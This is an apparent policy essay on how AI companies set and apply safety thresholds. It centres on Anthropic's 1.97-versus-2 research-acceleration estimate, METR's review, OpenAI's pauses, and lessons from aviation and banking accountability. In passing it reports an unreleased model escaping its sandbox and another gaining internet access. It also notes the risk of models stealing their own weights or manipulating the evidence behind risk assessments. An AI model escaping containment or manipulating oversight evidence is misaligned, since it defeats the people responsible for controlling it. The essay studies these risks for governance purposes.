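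That company has crossed the threshold if its current speed is compared with its past speed, which is how Cotra reads the policy. On that reading, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version, concludes that Anthropic had already crossed. The company has not crossed if its speed is compared with how fast it would be moving today without AI. The policy can be read as requiring a doubling on both comparisons, and Benzinga's account of the August report describes the verdict in terms of the second. If AI's share stayed at 80%, a doubling on the second comparison would require an overall acceleration of about 2.7. So two people who accept all of METR's figures can disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed because they read a clause differently.

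Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold seems to depend on people's judgment as well as the number. Anthropic chose what to measure, wrote the clause, held the data and made the official determination. METR chose the statistical method and the baseline period. None of these choices is unreasonable, but changing almost any of them could move Anthropic's result from one side of 2 to the other.

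### Evidence that readers cannot see

Outsiders can see only part of the remaining evidence that might settle the matter. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that it had drawn on hidden material, and it listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. They still have to trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR puts it.

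Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, gave the same reason and admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, writing that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

The reason has some merit, because publishing methods for faster research would increase the risk that the threshold addresses. But a company would also want to withhold those methods for commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell which motive decided a particular redaction. Anthropic does not redact everything it could. A few weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's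 Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto that review or remove any part of it, and made no redactions. But those reviewers had worked only from the internal version of the report, so they had fewer trade secrets to reveal.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR worked from records and interviews, and Brinsa adds that Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear right answers. Progress could have doubled on those tasks while hardly changing on the vaguer problems that take up much of a researcher's time.

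Porter's dam-builders had to produce figures that any two experts would agree on, and their opponents could redo the sums. Here METR is the only outside team to have done the sums. Its involvement is a large improvement on Anthropic's word alone, but nobody else can repeat the work to find any mistakes METR has made. Anthropic could fix this without telling its competitors anything, by showing the same evidence to a government institute or to a second group of evaluators with reason to be sceptical of the first. Mowshowitz goes further and thinks Congress should subpoena the evidence.

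### Met by expectation

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed the prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Zinner compared the versions and found that one passage changed twice in about two weeks:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred".
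- On 2 November, it added that it had in fact failed to identify one in time in the past. This version also included the statement that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It dropped a line saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

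Anthropic's system card for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated the day before the last of these. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also thought the model was not close to replacing its research staff, which is the other way to cross the threshold.

The two documents can both be correct, even though they seem to contradict each other. The system card is about one existing model, and the prospectus is about where Anthropic thinks its research is going. The policy allows either basis, since the company need only "observe or expect" a doubling. That wording let Anthropic say "not met" on a Monday and "met" on the Tuesday without changing its views.

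It makes sense to count expectations, because a policy that waited for proof would regularly apply too late. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. Researchers have to make a discovery, build it into a model, train the model and test it before any benchmark score goes up, and it takes several models to establish a trend. METR published its verdict on the July models 113 days after the date it covered. A company moving at twice the usual pace would make more than seven months' worth of ordinary progress in those 113 days.

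But an expectation is much harder to check than a measurement. METR could calculate 1.97 from Anthropic's July figures and argue about it. The November determination has no such figure. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts but could not publish them because of the redactions. Between 2 and 10 November the verdict changed from "may imminently meet" to "met", and Anthropic cited no new measurement in the filing to explain the change.

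Anthropic may still have been right, and it is unlikely to have been trying to look good by admitting that it had crossed a danger line. It may simply have been careful, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. But outsiders cannot tell whether the determination reflects a careful forecast or a change in legal advice. Anthropic could have made the determination checkable by publishing a prediction with it, such as the score it expects its best model to reach by next spring. If the score then followed the old trend, someone would have to explain why.

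### What the number did for outsiders

METR's two reviews show most clearly why a numeric threshold is useful. In May, METR had a job description and a staff survey to assess, and it could conclude only that Anthropic had not made its case. In November, it could conclude that the company's own figures implied 1.97, that crossing the threshold was plausible, and that the public wording had understated how close the judgment was. If the policy had required only "dramatic acceleration", Anthropic could have ended the discussion by replying that its acceleration was not yet dramatic.

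The number also made the matter easy to report. On the day METR published, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. The next day, Cotra used the same figure to argue that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, although the company had told investors only that it might cross it soon. Five days after METR published, Anthropic changed its official position, but nothing on record shows that METR's findings were the reason.

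However, the number let Anthropic publish a true statement that left out the most important thing it knew. A reader who hears "less than a factor of 2" will assume that somebody measured the factor and found it safely below 2. The private version shows that Anthropic's staff knew this was wrong. A verbal threshold would have allowed the same omission, but readers would be more likely to ask whose judgment it was, because "not yet dramatic" sounds like an opinion and "less than 2" sounds like a result.

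On balance the number seems to have helped, but mainly because METR could see the private report. Anyone who had only the public version in August learned little more from the threshold than they would have from an adjective. Anthropic could have given the public most of the same benefit with almost no extra effort by printing its central estimate, the range around it and the sentence about plausibly exceeding 2.

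### The shuttle's margin of safety

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, described a similar gap between what engineers estimate and what an organisation reports. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, he remarked, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights by the time it retired the fleet in 2011.

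Feynman could expose the disagreement because both groups had given numbers. If the managers had called the shuttle "very safe" and the engineers had called it "fairly safe", the gap would have been easy to miss. But he also found that a number could hide a problem. On earlier flights, hot gas had burned into the rubber seals of the booster rockets. In one case it burned a third of the way through, and officials described this as a safety factor of three, because the damage would have had to go three times as deep for the seal to fail. The designers had not intended the seals to burn at all. Feynman argued that the damage showed nobody understood what was happening, so there was no safety factor.

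Anthropic's case is much milder. The differences between its private and public versions were a few per cent and an admission of doubt, while the estimates of NASA's engineers and managers differed by a factor of a thousand. Nobody has died, and METR agrees that the risk was low. But Feynman's point about the seals applies to anyone who takes comfort from being just under a limit. An estimate of 1.97 is reassuring only to someone who knows why progress has sped up and can predict what it will do next. METR reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

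### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Anthropic had dealt with an earlier close call differently. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger set of protections against misuse for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. In a trial, people with the model scored about two and a half times as high on planning how to acquire a biological weapon as people with only the internet. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. It adopted the protections as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed it, as it could for previous models.

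In 2025, then, doubt counted in favour of caution. In August 2026, Anthropic thought it might plausibly have passed 2 but reported that it was below. The wording of the policy helps explain this. Anthropic must observe or expect the doubling itself, but it need only be plausible that AI is responsible for it. If "plausible" had applied to both, the sentence in the private report would have been enough to cross the threshold in August.

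How much difference this makes can be worked out roughly from METR's interval, whose ends lie at about 0.8 and 1.5 times the central estimate. Suppose that future estimates are uncertain to the same degree:

| Rule for deciding | Central estimate at which the threshold applies |
|---|---|
| Treat it as crossed unless the whole interval is below 2 | About 1.4 |
| Go by the central estimate | 2 |
| Treat it as crossed only when the whole interval is above 2 | About 2.5 |

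A company that switches from the first rule to the last loosens its policy as much as if it had raised the limit from 1.4 to 2.5, even though the published limit stays at 2. The strictest rule would produce false alarms, and a company might have to spend heavily on precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. That cost is worth debating in public, but Anthropic's policy does not state which rule it uses, so the debate has mostly been about whether 1.97 is below the limit of 2.

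## Who decides when a threshold is crossed

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide questions such as whether 1.97 is close enough to 2. Other AI companies also leave the decision to their own leaders, and some must do much more than others once a threshold is crossed. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back training in 2026, but each time the reason seems to have been an incident or an executive's judgement rather than a number. Banking, company law and military aviation offer some evidence on whether making a named person sign for such decisions would help.

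### Who has the last word

Under Anthropic's policy, specialists draft each Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have decided. The procedure does not cover a disagreement between the two of them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer also rules on what the policy means.

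If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already pose, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Requiring more signatures here is sensible because an argument from marginal risk is close to the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway. But the Responsible Scaling Officer decides whether the argument "plays a major role", which is a matter of interpretation. If the report mentions competitors only to support a conclusion that Anthropic says it would have reached regardless, the two executives can approve it alone.

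Employees provide another check. Anthropic promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 of them. They can also report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, to a board member if it concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not the quality of the results. Anthropic could therefore pass with a badly reasoned report if the two required people had approved it, which is roughly what Power would expect of an audit.

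When its models cross the research-speed threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and search the logs for signs of theft or sabotage, and test Claude's behaviour systematically. A separate column in the policy sets out the stronger arguments that every developer should have to make, but Anthropic declines to promise that it will meet those standards alone.

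Under its policy, Anthropic promises to delay development if it has, or will imminently have, a model past the threshold and also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise may never bind Anthropic.

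OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the decision-maker can reject. A board committee on safety and security can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI must do more than Anthropic when a model crosses a threshold, since a model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release. But the leader who wants the release also decides whether the safeguards are adequate and whether to accept the remaining risk.

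Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches an alert threshold triggers a review. Staff write a response plan, and one or more corporate councils approve it. If a model has reached a critical level, the company can make it generally available only after the appropriate body has accepted the argument that it is safe. The framework names three councils as examples and joins them with "and/or", so an outsider cannot tell which decided in a given case.

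xAI came closest to the idea of a responsible individual. In its 2025 policy it planned to give each main area of risk, such as weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, a "risk owner" who would be responsible for reducing it. The policy listed the areas but not the people. Being responsible for reducing a risk is also different from having the authority to stop a launch.

| Company | Who decides | What crossing a threshold does |
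|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Calls for planned precautions; requires outside review if the Risk Report is heavily redacted, and a delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Forces the company to have safeguards it considers adequate |
| Google DeepMind | One or more corporate councils | Starts a review that can block general release |
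| xAI (2025) | The company, with an owner for each area of risk | Rules out release if a test score misses its limit |

The wording of many frameworks gives companies even more discretion than the table suggests. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps such as pausing development. An executive can satisfy such a commitment by briefly considering a pause and rejecting it.

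### What Anthropic did after its determination

Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the research-speed threshold. Twenty days later, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes legislation and describes the steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily:

- It put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
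- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and began to move more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.
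- It adopted an experimental wait of 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on how to make later models more capable.

These are substantial steps, but under the policy the November determination did not require a pause. In the paragraph announcing the six-week delay, Amodei writes that Anthropic decided it needed a "higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He rules out an incident as the cause and does not mention the threshold there. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation for the pause in releases, which was that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic was therefore comparing the classifiers with a standard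 it had set for itself.

The threshold may still have influenced the people who made these decisions. The 14-day wait addresses the same danger that the threshold describes, that each model speeds up work on the next. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Amodei acknowledges the difference but thinks even a short wait gives researchers more time to study a new model.

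No rule required the six-week delay, so Anthropic could end it early without breaking one. Amodei has said the delay could last longer if Anthropic is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, which again leaves the judgement to the company. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was about to spend its computing power on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so outrageous that an employee would expose it, and outsiders have little else to go on. Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover some, but far from all, of the lost time.

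Amodei describes the delays as costly, but investors did not seem to mind. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that executives may sometimes overestimate the penalty for slowing down.

The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model past the threshold. Anthropic's determination may not have triggered that review, because Anthropic based it on future models. Read literally, the policy allows a company to be past the threshold without having a model past it. Anthropic has been more open than this reading would require, and has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. This helps with Thompson's problem that an overseer must be independent of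 an organisation and also know it well. But evaluators with access can only tell Anthropic, and perhaps the public, that a decision is wrong.

### What made OpenAI stop

OpenAI's pauses had clearer causes. In July, an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain it, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some frontier training and moving resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

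OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's concern to the incident and to preliminary evidence that a different model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. That threshold, which is verbal rather than numeric, helped make the case for slowing down. OpenAI cited it before establishing that Astra had crossed it. In its Risk Report that month, Anthropic did not resolve doubt in favor of caution as OpenAI had.

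The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It followed another containment failure, in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the safeguards the company has since adopted. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use and again before release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses in which a model can operate tools.

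Two of the safeguards are examples of limits that force an action. If monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. When someone orders a halt, the system stops the model's output within 35 seconds. The automatic stop can work without debate because reaching the internet is an event rather than a quantity someone has to estimate. The 35-second limit measures OpenAI's ability to stop the model, which an inspector could time, but the danger itself is much harder to measure. People still have to handle whatever the monitors miss and decide when it is safe to start again.

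| Step in 2026 | What prompted it, on the company's account |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | An incident, together with early evidence about a verbal threshold |
| OpenAI's September pause | An incident |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | Executives' judgement that safety and security should be better |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases | Classifiers that fell short of an internal standard |
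| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Executives' judgement, as an experiment |

Incidents probably have more force because they are harder to reinterpret and often have witnesses. Hugging Face would have known about its part in the July incident whatever OpenAI chose to publish. Nobody outside Anthropic could have known about the 1.97 unless Anthropic had shown METR its figures. But a threshold is meant to make a company act before the first serious incident, so waiting for incidents defeats its purpose.

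OpenAI has also brought in outsiders from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes procedures for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. METR is now embedded at both companies, which gives it an unusually good basis for comparing them but also makes the public depend heavily on one organisation's judgement.

### Britain's named bankers

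After the financial crisis, Britain tried to solve the problem of many hands in banking by deciding in advance which individuals would be held responsible. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided responsibility by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. At HBOS, a large bank that had needed a rescue, regulators had by then fined one executive, Peter Cummings, who ran its corporate lending.

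The Senior Managers Regime for banks began in March 2016. A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start work. The bank must write a statement of each manager's responsibilities and a map showing how the statements fit together without gaps. If the bank then breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager in charge of that area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had taken such steps, as British safety law does with employers, but it dropped this requirement before the regime started. The regulator must therefore prove that the manager failed to take them.

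The British bank TSB is an example of how the regime can work. In April 2018 it moved about five million customers to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts. The chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on a supplier's written confirmation that it was ready to run the system. Regulators first fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined Abarca £81,620, after finding that he had not done enough to check whether the supplier and its subcontractors were ready.

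Unlike the players in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiments, Abarca could not shift the blame by delegating, because the regulator treated checking the supplier as part of his job. An AI executive under the same rule could not defend a release by pointing to a contractor's uplift score of 1.9. They would need to show what they had asked about the participants, the task and the discarded trials.

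However, in its first decade the regime led to penalties for only a handful of senior managers, some of them for personal misconduct rather than poor oversight. For example, Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, was fined £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but kept his job. Parliament also made it a crime to recklessly cause a bank to fail, punishable by up to seven years in prison, but there are no known prosecutions.

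The regime may change behaviour even without many fines. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, evaluated it in 2020, the great majority of the firms surveyed reported that individuals were behaving better. This is fairly weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and other reforms had arrived at around the same time. A more certain benefit is that the map of responsibilities shows investigators where to start, and an AI company could publish such a map now.

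### What a chief executive's signature proves

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its quarterly and annual reports. They must state that they have evaluated the controls that produce the figures and that, to their knowledge, the report has no omissions that make it misleading. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison.

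The first chief executive tried under these provisions was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Scrushy had signed the accounts but claimed that subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A signature identifies who was responsible for knowing whether the accounts were accurate, but a criminal conviction requires proof that the signer knew they were false.

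Congress partly avoided this difficulty in another clause of the Act. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, its chief executive and finance chief must repay the bonuses they received, and any profits they made from selling company shares, in the year after the false figures came out, even if the misconduct was not theirs. Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million even though regulators had not accused him of any part in the fraud. Jenkins may have done nothing wrong, which fits Thompson's warning against treating legal liability as a measure of moral fault. But an executive who could lose a bonus this way has good reason to ask where the figures came from.

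Researchers disagree about how much certification achieved. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem studied the first large group of companies whose executives had to certify their accounts, in August 2002, and found no sign that investors valued the certification. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that after the Act managers manipulated earnings less through accounting estimates but more through real business decisions, such as cutting research or discounting goods to bring sales forward. Too much else changed in 2002 for either study to isolate the effect of certification. The second study suggests that executives who had to certify an uplift score might lower it honestly, by improving safeguards, or might shift their efforts to choices that the certification did not cover.

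The rule against misleading omissions would be especially useful for AI thresholds. Anthropic's public statement in August, "less than a factor of 2", was true, but an executive would have found it much harder to certify that the statement omitted nothing important.

Anthropic's prospectus offers a rough test of whether personal liability makes a company more candid, since executives and directors sign a prospectus and investors can sue them over it. On 2 November, three days before METR published its review, Anthropic warned in the prospectus that it might imminently meet the threshold. The threat of lawsuits may not explain this candour, because the evidence may have changed since August and Anthropic knew that METR's review was coming. Still, it is at least suggestive that Anthropic was franker in a document for which named people could be held liable if it was misleading.

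### The safety case for the Nimrod

If too much judgement is hidden behind numbers, a company could write that judgement down in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case about research speed could include the 1.97 figure, the range around it, the reasons to distrust it and the name of the person who vouches for each step. OpenAI argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability makes the systems harder to understand.

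The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006 one, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and published the Nimrod Review in October 2009. The Nimrod Review calls the safety case a "lamentable job from start to finish" and concludes that a competent one would have been the best chance to prevent the accident.

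Three organisations had worked on it. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, analysed the hazards but left more than 40% of them "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and gave its customer the impression the work was complete. A team at the Ministry of Defence managed the project and accepted the result. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off although its staff had not read BAE's reports. Each organisation could take comfort from the involvement of the other two.

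Haddon-Cave found that people had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for over 30 years was safe. The safety case was supposed to test that assumption, but the people who wrote it set out to document it instead. They classed a fire as improbable in the part of the Nimrod where the actual fire probably started, even though fuel leaks on the aircraft were common. Critics expect this kind of error from numbers. Replacing a threshold with a written argument therefore does not remove the guesses, and a long argument makes them easier to hide.

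The Review criticised ten individuals by name, across all three organisations, which the commission on the attacks of 11 September had avoided doing. It recommended shorter documents, written by people who knew the aircraft, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger instead of trying to prove safety. The Ministry of Defence set up a military aviation regulator in 2010. It also made named senior officers, known as duty holders, personally responsible for the risk to life in the aircraft they operate, and gave them the authority to ground those aircraft.

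Safety cases can work better when somebody has the power to reject them. After the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain barred offshore platforms from operating until the Health and Safety Executive had accepted their operators' safety cases. METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey in May was similarly useful because METR read the argument to find its faults, but METR could not have stopped Anthropic from using the model.

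AI adds a difficulty that the Nimrod's engineers did not have. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI automates much of its research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. An executive could then sign an argument that no person had fully worked through. For the signature to mean anything, Anthropic would have to give somebody enough time to find out whether the argument is true, and enough ways to check it without relying on the model.

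### A penalty that someone can actually impose

A numeric threshold can establish when a decision is due and a signature can record who made it, but the HealthSouth and TSB cases suggest that signatories are held accountable mainly when someone can penalise them. Company boards already have this power over chief executives, but they may find it hard to use. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal lost their seats. If a company depends on its chief executive, its board is badly placed to punish that person for releasing a model that has crossed a threshold.

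An outside regulator would depend less on the executive, but a fine imposed after a disaster would have to be very large to deter a risky launch. Suppose, with invented figures, that an executive gains $5 million in bonuses and shares by launching on time, and that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that investigators trace to the decision. The fine would have to reach $5 billion to outweigh the gain, and hardly anyone could pay that. Now suppose the executive can launch on time only by publishing a misleading test result, and that inspectors catch one in five such results. A penalty of $25 million would then be enough, and a ban from the industry might cost the executive about as much.

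This is a reason to penalise false or misleading reports whether or not any harm follows. To do so, inspectors need the internal report, the public report and the name of the person who approved the differences between them, but not the true probability of a catastrophe.

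## Who may change the threshold: framework revisions from 2023 to 2026

A company about to exceed a limit can raise the limit or change the measurement. JPMorgan did both in January 2012. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had a $95 million limit on its value at risk. Value at risk is an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, which at the 95% level JPMorgan used means on about one trading day in twenty.

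By the middle of the month the office had exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over a separate limit of $125 million. According to a US Senate subcommittee's March 2013 report, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million. At the end of January the office adopted a new model. On 27 January, the office's investments had a value at risk of $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one.

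The office was now well within its limit, and by the end of March its traders had roughly tripled the size of the portfolio. The portfolio went on to lose at least $6.2 billion. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. The bank's own inquiry found that staff had copied figures into the new model's spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. In May the bank returned to the old model and corrected the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

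Staff at the office believed that the old model overstated the risk. Banks often replace risk models for good reasons, and AI companies also have good reasons to revise their thresholds. But JPMorgan made the change while it was over the limit, and investors learned its effect only after the losses.

### The numbers in Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) put several numbers into version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. To test whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help, it proposed tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, such as writing a worm that spreads between badly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries and crossed the threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

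This threshold was stricter than it sounds. A model that succeeds on only one try in 15 could cross it, because it has about an even chance of at least one success in ten tries.

Anthropic also wanted a safety buffer, so it aimed to design tests that a model would trigger while its effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic would repeat the tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, so even a model that narrowly avoided triggering them would still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level at the next round. If a model triggered a test before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to pause training.

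If a test was too cautious, Anthropic's policy allowed the company to replace it, but only after pausing training, confirming that the model was not close to being dangerous, and getting the board to approve the revised policy. JPMorgan, by contrast, let its traders keep trading while it changed its risk model.

### Version 2.0 and four lapses

Anthropic dropped most of these numbers after 13 months, in October 2024. It stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required itself to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates. Reaching the autonomy threshold would now prompt more testing rather than stronger safeguards.

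Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand, and that it no longer thought the autonomy it had described was dangerous enough to require the next level of protection. But its changelog does not include its models' results on the autonomy tasks, so readers cannot tell whether the threshold moved because a model was close to it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a comparison of the two versions, points out that the first was also meant to cover the risk that a model might steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), while the second covered only theft by people.

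In the LessWrong forum discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, commenters disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. One argued that the decision now lay with a chief executive who had strong incentives to release models. Another replied that the old policy had not specified any test in full detail either. That is fair for biological weapons, but the old policy had included five sample tasks for autonomy, with a spending limit for each attempt and a pass mark.

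Anthropic also reviewed its first year and disclosed four lapses:

| Lapse | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| It completed a round of tests three days late | Extended the interval from three months to six |
| It replaced the sample autonomy tasks without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required | Removed the ambiguity |
| Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason in steps or keeping the best of several attempts | Began tracking such gaps systematically |
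| Tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer | Dropped the buffer requirement |

The three-day delay hardly matters. Anthropic had to count it as a lapse only because it had promised to test at a definite interval, whereas a promise to test "regularly" would not have set a deadline.

The missing buffer is much more serious, because Anthropic's argument that training could safely continue between tests depended on how far the model was from danger. Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict that distance with confidence. The missing techniques could matter too. If testers gave the model that succeeds on one try in 15 only a single attempt, it would pass about 7% of the tasks instead of half.

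Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking. In two cases, it responded partly by relaxing the rule it had broken. Each decision was reasonable, since rushing tests makes them worse and a buffer that nobody can measure gives false comfort. But if a company routinely relaxes the rules it breaks, it will always appear to be almost in compliance.

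### Two changes before a deadline

In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for automated research into a lower one, for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher, and a higher one, for a model that could dramatically accelerate progress. It also added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and dropped a promise to define the tests for each level of danger before it built models at the level below. Anthropic said it dropped the promise because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Less than two months later, it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and the promise would have required it to have defined the tests for level 4 by then.

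The next change came even closer to a deadline. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The previous text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Anthropic argued, plausibly, that terrorists were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to get an employee to steal it, and that few employees could steal it. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, has written that people disagreed about what the standard required, and that stopping sophisticated employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. If he is right, the revision adjusted the requirement to what the company could achieve before the launch.

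### What version 3.0 took out and put in

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that description. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic sorted its old commitments into two groups. It still promises to maintain its existing protections whatever its competitors do, but it now only recommends that the whole industry adopt more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model.

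Anthropic also started publishing Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with dates. Its goals included publishing a plan for policymakers by July 2026 and having excellent internal teams that attack its own safeguards by January 2027. Outsiders can easily check whether Anthropic met many of these dates, while a probability of catastrophe is much harder to check. But Anthropic calls the items goals rather than hard commitments, and missing one does not delay a release.

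Anthropic removed the lower research threshold two weeks after acknowledging how hard it had become to rule out that a model had crossed it. Crossing it would have obliged the company to publish a case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from models pursuing bad goals. Anthropic kept the higher threshold, which a model would cross if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

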